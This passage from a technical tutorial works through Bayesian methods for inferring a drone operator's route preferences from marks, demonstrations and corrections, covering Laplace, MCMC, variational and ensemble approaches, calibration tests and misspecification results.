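A rescuer could answer 50 calibration questions in training, but not during a search. Peng and colleagues also suggest using pauses and verbal retractions as evidence, which would require no extra questions. During a rescue, though, a pause before a mark might only mean that someone was talking on the radio. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method gains nothing from people who always say they are very confident, and that it loses accuracy when someone uses the confidence levels differently from one task to another.

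### Demonstrated routes and the skill behind them

An operator can also fly a stretch by hand and leave the software to work out what made that route attractive. The usual model is a Boltzmann-rational user, who chooses better options exponentially more often but not always:

P(route) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the route)

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better route. If a trail route is worth 2 and a stream route is worth 1, the person takes the trail 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5.

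When the person decides step by step, the probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)])  with  V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of the action plus the value of what it leads to. The sum runs over the available actions, and V(s) makes their probabilities add up to one. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each move has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, this product equals the formula for choosing a whole route. A step with only one way forward has a probability of one and gives no evidence, while a step at a fork between the trail and the stream can give a lot.

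Both formulas depend only on the product of β and the weights. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the formulas can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. To estimate β, a designer has to fix the scale of the weights in some other way.

Even then, assuming the wrong β can make the software's estimate far too certain. Suppose an expert takes the preferred branch of a fork 95% of the time and a novice 60%. At three forks between a trail and a stream, an operator takes the trail twice and the stream once. If preferences for trails and streams were equally probable beforehand, software that assumes an expert now gives a 95% probability that the operator prefers trails. Software that starts with equal probabilities for expert and novice gives only 66%, because the one inconsistent choice is also evidence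 about skill, and the probability that the operator is a novice rises to 83%.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, infer the two together:

P(w, β | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w, β) × P(w, β)

The formula in their paper uses the inverse of β, so a larger number means less skill. In their simulations, a person steers a mobile robot across a map with preferred roads, busy areas, slow zones and places to avoid. The weights describe how much the person cares about each kind of zone and about keeping the path short. The software used between 5 and 20 candidate sets of weights, each combined with six levels of skill, and up to 20 demonstrations.

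Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared this with software that always assumed a skill level from the wrong group, such as high skill for a novice. When its preference estimates were used to compute the value of situations, the errors were about 100 times larger than with joint inference. This was a severe test of a fixed assumption, since a designer's guess about skill would often be closer. The test also favoured joint inference, because the true weights and skill were among the candidates. When they were not, the errors were about six times larger.

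The software could usually classify a person's skill as low, medium or high after about five demonstrations, but it needed about 15 to estimate their preferences well. Within the low-skill group, it could not distinguish the two noisiest levels even after 20 demonstrations.

Ray and colleagues avoid demonstrations partly because operators may not draw routes that make the best use of the aircraft. But RINAO's accuracy parameter is also an assumption about skill, and the same approach could estimate it for each operator. Six marks would provide little evidence of an operator's accuracy. Training records could provide more, if the operator is about as accurate in training as on a mission. An apparent lack of skill may also mean that the model of the user is wrong in some other way, and checking for that requires separate tests.

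### Directional corrections

An operator who lets the drone fly itself may still nudge it now and then. A nudge to the left might mean that the destination is on the left, or that the operator wants the drone to pass an obstacle on that side. Peltzer, Asmar and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions*, infer the goal and the preferred route together. The robot converts each nudge into the location it would reach by moving one step in that direction, and assigns it the probability

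P(indicated location | goal, route preference) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost is the length of the shortest path that starts with the indicated step, respects the route preference and reaches the goal. This is the Boltzmann model again, with path length in place of negative reward.

Suppose a drone is heading for one of two equally likely clearings behind a hill, one on the left and one on the right. Passing the hill on the opposite side from the clearing adds 2 to the path length, and β is 1.5. The operator nudges the drone left. Software that models only the goal gives this nudge a probability of 0.95 if the goal is the left clearing and 0.05 if it is the right one, so the probability it assigns to the left clearing rises from 0.5 to 0.95. But the operator may want the right clearing and be steering around power lines on that side of the hill.

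Suppose the software also allows for the operator preferring one side, with left and right equally probable, and that a nudge towards the other side would add 2 to the path because the drone would have to turn back. Whichever clearing is the goal, a left nudge has a probability of 0.95 if the operator prefers the left side and 0.05 otherwise. After a left nudge, the software therefore assigns a 95% probability to a preference for the left side and still assigns 50% to each clearing. Another nudge once the drone is past the hill can identify the destination.

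Real maps have many obstacles, and the number of possible ways around them grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. Peltzer and colleagues extend the edges of every obstacle into straight lines across the map, which divide the free space into convex regions, or polytopes. A route preference is then a choice, for each region, of which neighbouring region to enter next. Two paths that pass an obstacle on different sides cross different sequences of regions, so they can be distinguished.

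With eight regions, three exits from each and ten possible goals, there are 3⁸ × 10 = 65,610 combinations. To avoid updating them all, Peltzer and colleagues assume that a nudge depends only on the goal and the favoured exit from the robot's current region. Each update then involves only 3 × 10 = 30 combinations. On maps with 8, 56 and 73 regions, updates took 74, 29 and 38 milliseconds. The simplification ignores links between the exits favoured in different regions. For example, someone who wants the robot to go from one region to the next is unlikely to want it to come straight back.

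The experiments used simulated humans, with route preferences that the researchers had written in by hand, such as going around a table counter-clockwise. The main test took place on a 10 × 10 grid with eight regions. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal within 30 steps and left every region by the preferred exit. The researchers compared four methods on six combinations of start and goal, with 50 runs of each:

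- The compliant robot followed each input, continued in the same direction for five steps if no other arrived, and then stopped.
- The goal-only robot inferred the destination but ignored route preferences.
- The route-inference robot inferred both.
- The blended robot also inferred both, but followed the human's input directly whenever its own belief was too uncertain.

| Steps between inputs | Compliant | Goal only | Route inference | Blended |
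|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

When the human gave input at every step, simply complying with it succeeded most often. Inference had an advantage once inputs became sparse. With one input per 30 steps, the length of the whole mission, route inference succeeded in only 30% of runs and goal-only inference in 16%. The definition of success also favoured route inference, because the goal-only method had no reason to use the preferred exits.

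In one harder case, the goal was in the upper left of the map, but the simulated human wanted the robot to pass to the right of an obstacle on the way, and gave noisy directions at every step. Both robots kept a probability distribution over ten possible goals, but the goal-only robot could not represent a deliberate detour. It therefore treated each nudge to the right as evidence against the true goal and quickly became confident that the goal was elsewhere. When the human's directions finally pointed straight at the goal, they were not enough to overcome that confidence, and in the run that Peltzer and colleagues illustrate, the robot failed to search the upper left in time. The route-inference robot's uncertainty fell more slowly, and it reached the goal.

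Route inference can also produce the wrong estimate of what a person wants. The shapes of the obstacles determine the regions, so a cluttered room can produce very small ones. A person who nudges the robot in one of these small regions may want it to take a particular way around a whole row of desks, but the model may infer only a preference about the next step. Peltzer and colleagues suggest basing the regions on the layout of the space, so that small details of an obstacle's shape matter less.

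## Computing the distribution from a few observations

The prior and the likelihood determine the posterior. When the operator could only value trails or streams, computing it took two multiplications and a division by the sum of the products. But weights can take any value, so the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no exact formula when the likelihood is logistic.

With one weight, a computer can evaluate prior × likelihood at a hundred values and add up the results. The model fitted to the expert's six points has seven weights, and a grid with a hundred values for each has 10¹⁴ combinations. Evaluating them all at a million per second would take about three years, so practical methods approximate the posterior instead.

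### One mark, worked by hand

Suppose the operator puts one visit mark on a trail cell, where the trail feature equals 1. If we ignore slips (α = 1) and give the trail weight θ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 10, the posterior density of θ is proportional to σ(θ) × exp(−θ²/20).

Without the prior, the best-fitting weight would run to infinity. With the prior, the logarithm of the density is log σ(θ) − θ²/20, up to a constant, and its slope is zero where

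θ = 10 (1 − σ(θ))

At θ = 1.6 the right-hand side is 1.68, and at 1.7 it is 1.54. The two sides are equal at about θ = 1.63, which is the MAP estimate.

The curvature of the log posterior at its peak determines the uncertainty. The prior contributes 1/10 and the mark contributes σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) = 0.137, for a total of 0.237. The variance is the reciprocal, 1/0.237, or about 4.2.

A second identical mark moves the estimate to about 2.13 and the variance to 3.4. It reduces the variance by only 0.8, compared with 5.8 for the first mark, because at a weight of 1.63 the probability of a visit mark there was already 0.84.

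The model can also include a water feature with the same prior, whose weight no mark has updated. Cell A has only the trail. Cell B has the trail and water, so its value is the sum of the two weights, and the variance of that value is the sum of their variances.

| | Mean value | Variance | Chance that the value is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A, after one mark | 1.63 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Cell B, after one mark | 1.63 | 14.2 | 33% |
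| Cell A, after two marks | 2.13 | 3.4 | 13% |
| Cell B, after two marks | 2.13 | 13.4 | 28% |

A point estimate contains only the first column of numbers, so it does not distinguish the two cells. More marks on trail-only cells would never bring the variance of cell B below 10. Which cell the drone should visit depends on how its planner treats risk.

### The Laplace approximation

This calculation is the Laplace approximation for one weight. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Ray and colleagues use it in RINAO for all the weights at once:

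1. Add the logarithm of the prior to the logarithm of each mark's probability.
2. Climb to the peak θ* with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature from changes in the slope and uses it to choose each step.
3. Compute the matrix A of second derivatives at the peak, with the sign reversed. When α = 1, A = Σ₀⁻¹ + Σⱼ σ(rⱼ)(1 − σ(rⱼ)) φⱼφⱼᵀ, where Σ₀ is the prior covariance and the sum runs over the marks.
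4. Take θ* as the mean of the weights and A⁻¹ as their covariance, and use them to compute the mean and variance of every cell.

The matrix also gives the covariances. If the operator had put the single mark on cell B, the trail and water weights would each have a mean of 1.06 and a variance of 6.7, with a covariance of −3.3. The covariance is negative because the mark is evidence only about the sum of the two weights, as in the valley where the trail follows the stream.

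Inverting A takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. The expert who gave nine directions needed 15 weights, so the inversion takes about ten times as long as it would with seven weights. A laptop still inverts a matrix of that size almost instantly, and the cubic growth matters only for much longer lists of features. RINAO's inference took 1.74 seconds on average on a consumer laptop. The number of map cells affects only the final step.

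The Laplace approximation keeps only the posterior's peak and the curvature there. After one visit mark, the exact posterior has a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 5.1, compared with 1.63 and 4.2 in the Laplace fit. A visit mark is strong evidence against a very negative weight but puts no upper limit on the weight, so the exact posterior has a long right tail. The Laplace fit gives a 21% chance that the operator dislikes trails, while the exact posterior gives 16%.

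A posterior with two peaks causes a much larger error. With a Gaussian prior and α = 1, the posterior can have only one peak. With RINAO's setting of α = 0.9, it can have more than one, because the software can treat surprising marks as slips.

Suppose the operator lists trails as a priority, which gives the trail weight a prior of N(6, 3), assuming the 3 is a variance. The operator then marks four trail cells red. Either trails matter less than the priority suggested, or the red marks were mistakes or had some other cause. The posterior has peaks at 0.45 and 5.7, and the probability that the weight is above 3 is 49%.

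A Laplace fit at the taller peak, which is at 0.45, puts that probability at 1%. If the optimizer starts from the prior mean of 6, it will probably stop at the other peak, where the fit gives 90%. Either fit would have a modest variance, which could make its answer look reliable.

Starting the climb from several places can reveal the problem. In this example, combining the two Gaussians, each weighted by its peak height times its width, gives the correct 49%. The Laplace approximation with several starts is a sensible default when there are a few dozen weights, the evidence is direct, such as marks or comparisons, and an operator is waiting for the map.

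### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a long list of sampled weights instead of a formula. The sampler proposes a value near its current one and compares their posterior densities. If the proposed value is more probable, the sampler moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the densities. It records its current value after each proposal, whether or not it moved.

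With one visit mark, for example, the density is proportional to 0.72 at a weight of 2 and 0.28 at a weight of 5, so the sampler accepts a move from 2 to 5 with probability 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels out of this ratio. In the long run, the share of samples in any range equals the posterior probability of that range, whatever the shape of the posterior.

For six marks and seven weights, each comparison takes a few dozen multiplications, so a laptop could draw a very large sample in seconds. Demonstrated routes take much more computation, because the probability of each step depends on the value of everything it leads to. Evaluating one candidate reward function therefore requires planning with it.

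PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced, reduces this cost by reusing earlier plans:

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible ones and compute its best policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. This is cheap, because for a fixed policy the values of actions are a linear function of the rewards.
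4. If another action is now better somewhere, revise the policy, starting from the old one.
5. Accept or reject the proposal by the usual rule, and return to step 2.

Brown and Niekum (2017) note in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the revision typically takes only a few steps. They also require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, because otherwise multiplying every weight by a positive constant would change the size of any loss without changing the best policy.

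Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. If the expert's assumed reliability stays fixed, this limits how strongly the demonstrations can favour one reward function over another. Rescaling the rewards afterwards, as they suggest, leaves the best policy unchanged, but smaller rewards with the same reliability describe a more random expert. The theorem therefore gives little assurance when the evidence is strong.

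Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes the Q-values directly, meaning the long-run value of each action in each situation, and works backwards to the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the next situation)

If flying onto a trail cell has a Q-value of 5, the next situation is worth 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. The sampler uses the Q-values to compute the likelihood and the rewards to compute the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can use the gradient of this calculation to propose distant values that are still probable.

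The table gives the computing time in seconds per effective sample on small grid maps. An effective sample carries as much information as one independent draw, and successive samples in a chain carry less because they resemble each other.| Method | 9-cell map | 36-cell map | 144-cell map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
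| Original PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246.4 |

At these rates, PolicyWalk would take 68 hours to draw a thousand effective samples on the largest map, and ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. The search area in the RINAO trial has about 27 times as many cells as that map. On simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft, where the situation varies continuously, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours.

The samples can show separate explanations that a single Gaussian would merge. In the nine-cell map, the expert heads for a corner where the task ends. Some samples give that corner a positive reward. Others give it a mildly negative one, but only when other cells have negative rewards too. The expert may like the corner or may be leaving somewhere worse. The same ambiguity arises when a drone flies straight to its landing site.

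Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid planning in a different way. They assume a collection of earlier tasks for which both the behaviour and the reward function are known. The reward may be known, for example, from clinical notes that state the goal of a treatment. They estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward from what experts with similar rewards did in similar situations. A rescue team could build such a collection by telling operators in training what to value, but the estimate would be poor for preferences unlike any in the collection.

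MCMC can also fail when the distribution's peaks are far apart, because a sampler that takes small steps may never move from one to another. Running several chains from different starting points helps detect this, since chains that have covered the same distribution should agree. MCMC is usually the best choice when planning takes little compute or the computation can run overnight. It can also provide a reference for checking faster methods on small problems.

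### Variational inference

Variational inference starts with a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to bring one of them, q, as close to the posterior as possible. It does this by maximising

(average log-likelihood under q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the prior. The first term favours weights that explain the evidence, and the second keeps q from moving or narrowing more than the evidence justifies.

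For the single visit mark, the best Gaussian has a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 4.9, close to the exact values of 2.2 and 5.1. It does better than the Laplace fit because the objective averages over the whole Gaussian instead of using only the curvature at one point. But if the posterior has two well-separated peaks, a Gaussian fitted with this objective tends to cover only one of them.

With demonstrations, the optimiser also has to know how the Q-values change when the reward changes, which would mean differentiating through the planning. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward in each situation, and the other gives a single estimate of the Q-values. An extra term in the objective, with strength λ, keeps them consistent:

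λ log q(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′))

The inner brackets contain the reward that the Q-values imply. The method, AVRIL, needs no repeated planning and can learn entirely from logged behaviour, so it is suited to medical records. AVRIL took one to five minutes on the tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

AVRIL's main weakness is that it understates the uncertainty about the reward, because it ties the reward to a single estimate of the Q-values when many sets of Q-values could explain the same behaviour. In a nine-cell test by Bajgar and colleagues, with λ at 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five cells, while MCMC gave between 40 and 64 for the same cells. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost nothing in eight cells, and lowering λ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ.

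In its original form, AVRIL also learns nothing about places the demonstrator never visited. When an operator always steers around a cliff, the software can infer a dislike of cliffs only if it models where the other routes would have led. Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL such a model for the nine-cell test, and the variance still collapsed.

QVIRL (2026) puts the distribution on the Q-values. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and a kernel on those positions determines how the errors in different Q-values vary together. QVIRL then calculates the rewards backward from the Q-values, as ValueWalk does.

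That calculation uses the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several Gaussians and so is not itself Gaussian. For example, if the values of two routes are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the better route is worth 0.56 on average. QVIRL replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of approximately the right mean and variance. A simpler version uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean, which gives an average of 0 in this example. When the best action is unclear, the simpler version therefore underestimates the value of the next situation and overestimates the current reward.

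QVIRL misses the skew of the true posterior and loses some accuracy in the tails, but on small maps its uncertainty estimates were much closer to MCMC's than AVRIL's were. On large or continuous problems, the user must also choose how much weight to give the prior, because the software can compare q with the prior only at a sample of situations. Both methods make sense when the evidence consists of long demonstrations or camera images and MCMC would take too long. QVIRL can learn from the raw pixels of a video game. Neither network is necessary for a few marks on a map with listed features.

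### Ensembles and neural reward models

Ensembles, like the 16 networks that learned terrain costs from an hour of driving, measure uncertainty by how much their models disagree. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), this is the most common approach for reward models, which learn from human preferences and guide the training of language models. It works with almost any network and needs no formula for the posterior.

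As with the linear cost maps for off-road driving, the models may agree even when there is very little data. After one visit mark on a trail, five linear models that each reach the MAP estimate will all have a trail weight of 1.63 and a water weight of 0, although the posterior variance of cell B is 14.2. If the designer leaves out the prior, the mark doesn't change the water weights from their random starting values, so the models' disagreement about water depends only on how the designer chose those values.

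One remedy is to pull each model towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The water weights would then have the correct variance of 10, although five models would still give only a rough estimate of it.

Larger networks in an ensemble can also become too alike as training continues. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, a 2025 paper on drone manoeuvres, warns that this weakens the uncertainty estimate. Its method tests each network on the newest preferences before retraining and resets those that perform poorly, which helps keep the ensemble diverse.

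Another drawback is the amount of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which every member retrains on all the answers so far whenever a new one arrives. If each retraining makes one pass through the data, each member will have processed 5,050 answers in total after the 100th arrives.

Zhou and Biyik instead keep a Gaussian over the parameters of a single network and update it using only the newest answer. A full covariance matrix for a network with 10,000 parameters would have 100 million entries, so they train the network briefly on a small starting set, find the few directions in which its parameters moved most, and keep the Gaussian over those directions alone. They make each update with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the likelihood with a straight line near the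 current estimate. They report that this was much faster than an ensemble and at least as well calibrated. But the method cannot represent uncertainty outside the chosen directions, so a poor starting set could hide a preference, just as a missing feature can.

A still simpler method is to treat only the last layer of the network as uncertain. The earlier layers turn each option into a list of d learned features, and the last layer multiplies them by weights, just as RINAO does with trails and streams. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), this requires one run of the network plus a calculation that grows with d². With 1,000 learned features, that calculation takes about a million multiplications per option. The features remain a point estimate, so this method works best when the network has already learned from earlier data which properties matter and only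 needs the new user's evidence to determine their weights.

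## Testing whether the stated uncertainty can be trusted

Two methods can start from the same prior, likelihood and evidence and still produce very different variances, as AVRIL and MCMC did on the nine-cell map. Anyone using a planner that takes risk into account needs to know which variance to rely on. The usual standard is calibration, which means, for example, that over many cases 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

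### Coverage of credible intervals

A 90% credible interval holds 90% of the posterior probability. After one visit mark on a trail, the Laplace fit had a mean of 1.63 and a variance of 4.2, so its 90% interval for the trail weight runs from −1.7 to 5.0. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value. Nobody knows a real operator's trail weight, so a tester can measure coverage only with simulated users or with people who act out assigned preferences.

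A handful of cases gives only a rough estimate of coverage. If ten people act out assigned preferences, all ten intervals would contain the assigned weight about 5% of the time even if the true coverage were only 74%. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% with reasonable reliability takes roughly 70 independent cases. Ten cases are usually enough to expose a gross failure, because with 52% coverage, nine or more of the ten intervals would contain the assigned weight only 1.5% of the time. Intervals for several weights of the same person are not independent cases, since the same marks determine them all.

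Inference can also have good coverage and still be useless. If operators' weights follow the prior, software that ignores every mark and returns the prior has perfect coverage. Average coverage of 90% can come from 100% coverage for trails and 80% for streams.

### Log score on held-out choices

Another test works with real operators, because it needs only their marks. The tester hides some marks, computes the posterior from the rest, and records the probability the software gives to each hidden mark's actual colour. The log score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, and higher is better.

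Suppose two programs each predict the colours of ten hidden marks and each get eight right. One gives every prediction a probability of 99% and the other 80%. Their average log scores are −0.93 and −0.50. Giving every prediction a probability of 50% would score −0.69, so the first program scores worse than a coin toss despite getting eight right.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested QVIRL on the video game Pong. IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate, averaged 20.0 points a game, and QVIRL 19.7. But on held-out actions of the expert, IQ-Learn's log score was −12.4 and QVIRL's was −2.1. Guessing evenly among Pong's six actions would score −1.8 per action. If the reported scores are also averages per action, QVIRL avoided extreme overconfidence but did not predict the expert well.

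A reliability diagram shows at which stated probabilities the predictions are overconfident. Zhou and Biyik sorted predictions into ten bins by stated probability, so that the share of correct predictions in each bin can be compared with the probability stated there. Their method and one based on MCMC had the lowest calibration errors of the five compared. With six marks, most of the ten bins would be empty.

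Six marks of the same colour are even less informative. The RINAO expert placed six visit points, so software that predicted "visit" everywhere could not be wrong. Its log score would improve as its predictions became more certain, so the widest prior on the trail weight and the most extreme estimate would score best.

Accurate predictions of held-out marks also do not show that the reasons behind those predictions are right. Held-out marks from the valley where the trail follows the stream cannot distinguish the trail weight from the stream weight, so the tester also has to hold out marks from the next valley.

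### Simulated users with known preferences

With simulated users, the tester chooses the true reward, generates behaviour from it and checks what the software infers. In a study published in August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues did this for QVIRL on 100 maps of 8 × 8 cells. Each map had a random Gaussian reward in every cell and randomly placed end points. A simulated Boltzmann-rational expert (β = 2) gave five demonstrations of five steps on each map, which could cover at most 25 of the 64 cells. For reference, the researchers used the ValueWalk sampler to draw 5,000 samples from the posterior for each map.

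| | ValueWalk (sampling) | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward in almost half of the cells. The last row means that AVRIL's density at the true reward was typically about 170 times lower than QVIRL's. AVRIL performed this poorly even though the researchers had set its λ on ten other maps to match the sampler as closely as possible.

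QVIRL's 90.1% coverage is good evidence about its 90% intervals, but not about the far tails. Cautious policies depend on those tails, and they did worse in the worst cases when derived from QVIRL than when derived from sampling.

By Bayes' rule, an exact posterior has correct coverage on average if the true rewards come from the prior and the behaviour comes from the assumed likelihood. Under those conditions, a failure such as AVRIL's must come from how the posterior was computed. Success under the same conditions is limited evidence. The simulated expert chose its actions by the formula that QVIRL assumes, so the test could not reveal that real people choose differently.

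People who act out assigned preferences provide a harder test, because they hesitate, misread and forget in their own ways. Peng and colleagues, for example, had eight participants act out temperature preferences. The tester still chooses the preferences, though, and usually chooses ones that the software can represent.

### Rerunning with other priors

The simplest test is to change the prior and see whether the answer changes. In the first example, the operator marked a crossing and then a cell with only a stream. With a prior of 0.6 for trails, the posterior probability of trails was 0.48. A prior of 0.5 gives 0.38, and a prior of 0.8 gives 0.71. The answer still depends heavily on the prior, so two marks are too few to tell whether the operator wants trails.

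*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows how much the starting belief can matter. In its simulations, a person demonstrates ten times how a robot arm should carry a cup or a kitchen utensil, but neglects one or two features they care about, such as the distance to a bystander. The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of movements. In a standard posterior, the careless demonstrations also count as evidence about the neglected features, so the robot begins its questions with a misleading belief.

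The researchers kept the demonstrations but changed the belief the questions started from. One version kept what the demonstrations had revealed about the well-taught features, discarded what they implied about the neglected ones, and held the weights of apparently irrelevant features near zero. This version beat the standard one by 13.0% after five answers and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the movements the robot ranked highest. The gap was largest after four answers, at 30.8%.

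If rerunning the inference with several different priors gives the same answer, the evidence has outweighed the priors, but the answer can still be wrong. Every run uses the same features and likelihood, so an error in either affects all of them.

### A posterior that narrows around a false answer

Suppose an operator values trail cells at 3 on ridges and at −3 on the valley floor, because a ground team is already walking the valley. The software has a feature for trails but none for ridges. The operator marks equal numbers of both kinds, so about half the marks are blue and half red. With a prior variance of 10 and no allowance for slips, the posterior for the value of any trail cell is as follows.

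| Marks on trail cells | Estimated value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −1.3 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

No trail cell is worth close to 0 to this operator, but each new mark makes the software more certain that all trail cells are worth close to 0.

The four tests give almost no warning. The software predicts blue with a probability of 50%, and half the hidden marks are blue, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Testing on simulated users with a single trail weight would confirm that the computation is correct. Raising the prior variance from 10 to 100 would have no visible effect after 100 marks. The log score would be no better than random guessing, but it would be the same for an operator who really was indifferent to trails.

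Bayesian inference generally behaves this way when no hypothesis is true. As evidence accumulates, the posterior settles on the weights whose predictions come closest to the person's behaviour, even if those predictions are poor. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. The goal-only robot grew confident about the wrong destination for the same reason, since it could not represent a deliberate detour.

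### When the model of the person is wrong

Even with a complete set of features, software can infer the wrong preferences if it uses an incorrect model of how preferences turn into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the extreme case, in which nothing is known about the person's rationality. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Its first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

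Whatever policy the software then follows, some reward function it cannot rule out makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations also fails, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the person's only reward comes from doing exactly what they did. An explanation in which the person has the opposite of their true preferences, and always plans to get the worst result by those preferences, is also nearly as simple as the true one.

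RINAO's formula for marks contains a small instance of this. Replacing the accuracy α with 1 − α and the cell's value r with −r leaves the probability of a visit mark unchanged. No number of marks can therefore distinguish an operator who loves trails and marks correctly 90% of the time from one who hates trails and picks the wrong colour 90% of the time. Software that tried to learn α with equal prior probability on both cases would keep assigning equal probability to two opposite maps. The designer has to assume that operators are right more often than wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because observation alone cannot supply it. This one is easy to accept, and their theorem doesn't prevent inference once the designer has made it.

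#### Which errors are harmless

Real designers know something about how people choose, but their models are only approximately right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors do no damage when the software has unlimited data:

- A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error at all.
- The Boltzmann model still finds a reward function with the right best policies, provided that the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often.
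- For the Boltzmann model to rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones, the only permissible error is a wrong β.

The last result is a theorem about the ranking of policies after unlimited data, so it is consistent with the example of three choices at a fork, where assuming an expert gave 95% for trails and allowing for a novice gave 66%. A wrong β can leave the ranking intact and still make the software far too certain after three choices.

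The same paper proves that the standard models cannot guarantee identifying the best policies if the software assumes the wrong discount rate or the wrong effects of actions. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. With any error in the discount rate or the effects of actions, however small, the inferred reward can be 0.5 away from the true one. Skalse and Abate had expected in the earlier paper that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

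The cause is the freedom that Cao and colleagues described. Behaviour leaves the long-run value of each situation undetermined, so software that assumes a discount of 0.98 can add a reward of

0.98 × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

to every step without changing the behaviour it predicts. Let Φ be 1,000 in a meadow and 0 elsewhere. If the operator's real discount is 0.99, the added terms no longer cancel, and each step into the meadow carries a false penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A larger Φ makes the penalty as large as anyone likes.

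A prior that favours small rewards makes a Φ of 1,000 very improbable, which probably removes the worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward stays in the set. The theorems also concern sequences of actions, so they are relevant to routes that the operator flies by hand, but RINAO's formula for marks has no discount rate.

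#### When the error stays bounded

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it begins with a negative result. When actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still produce a squared error in the inferred parameters that exceeds half its largest possible value. The example is contrived, because the person departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

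They then proved a bound for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. The bound requires both the person's behaviour and the model to have some minimum curvature, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition.

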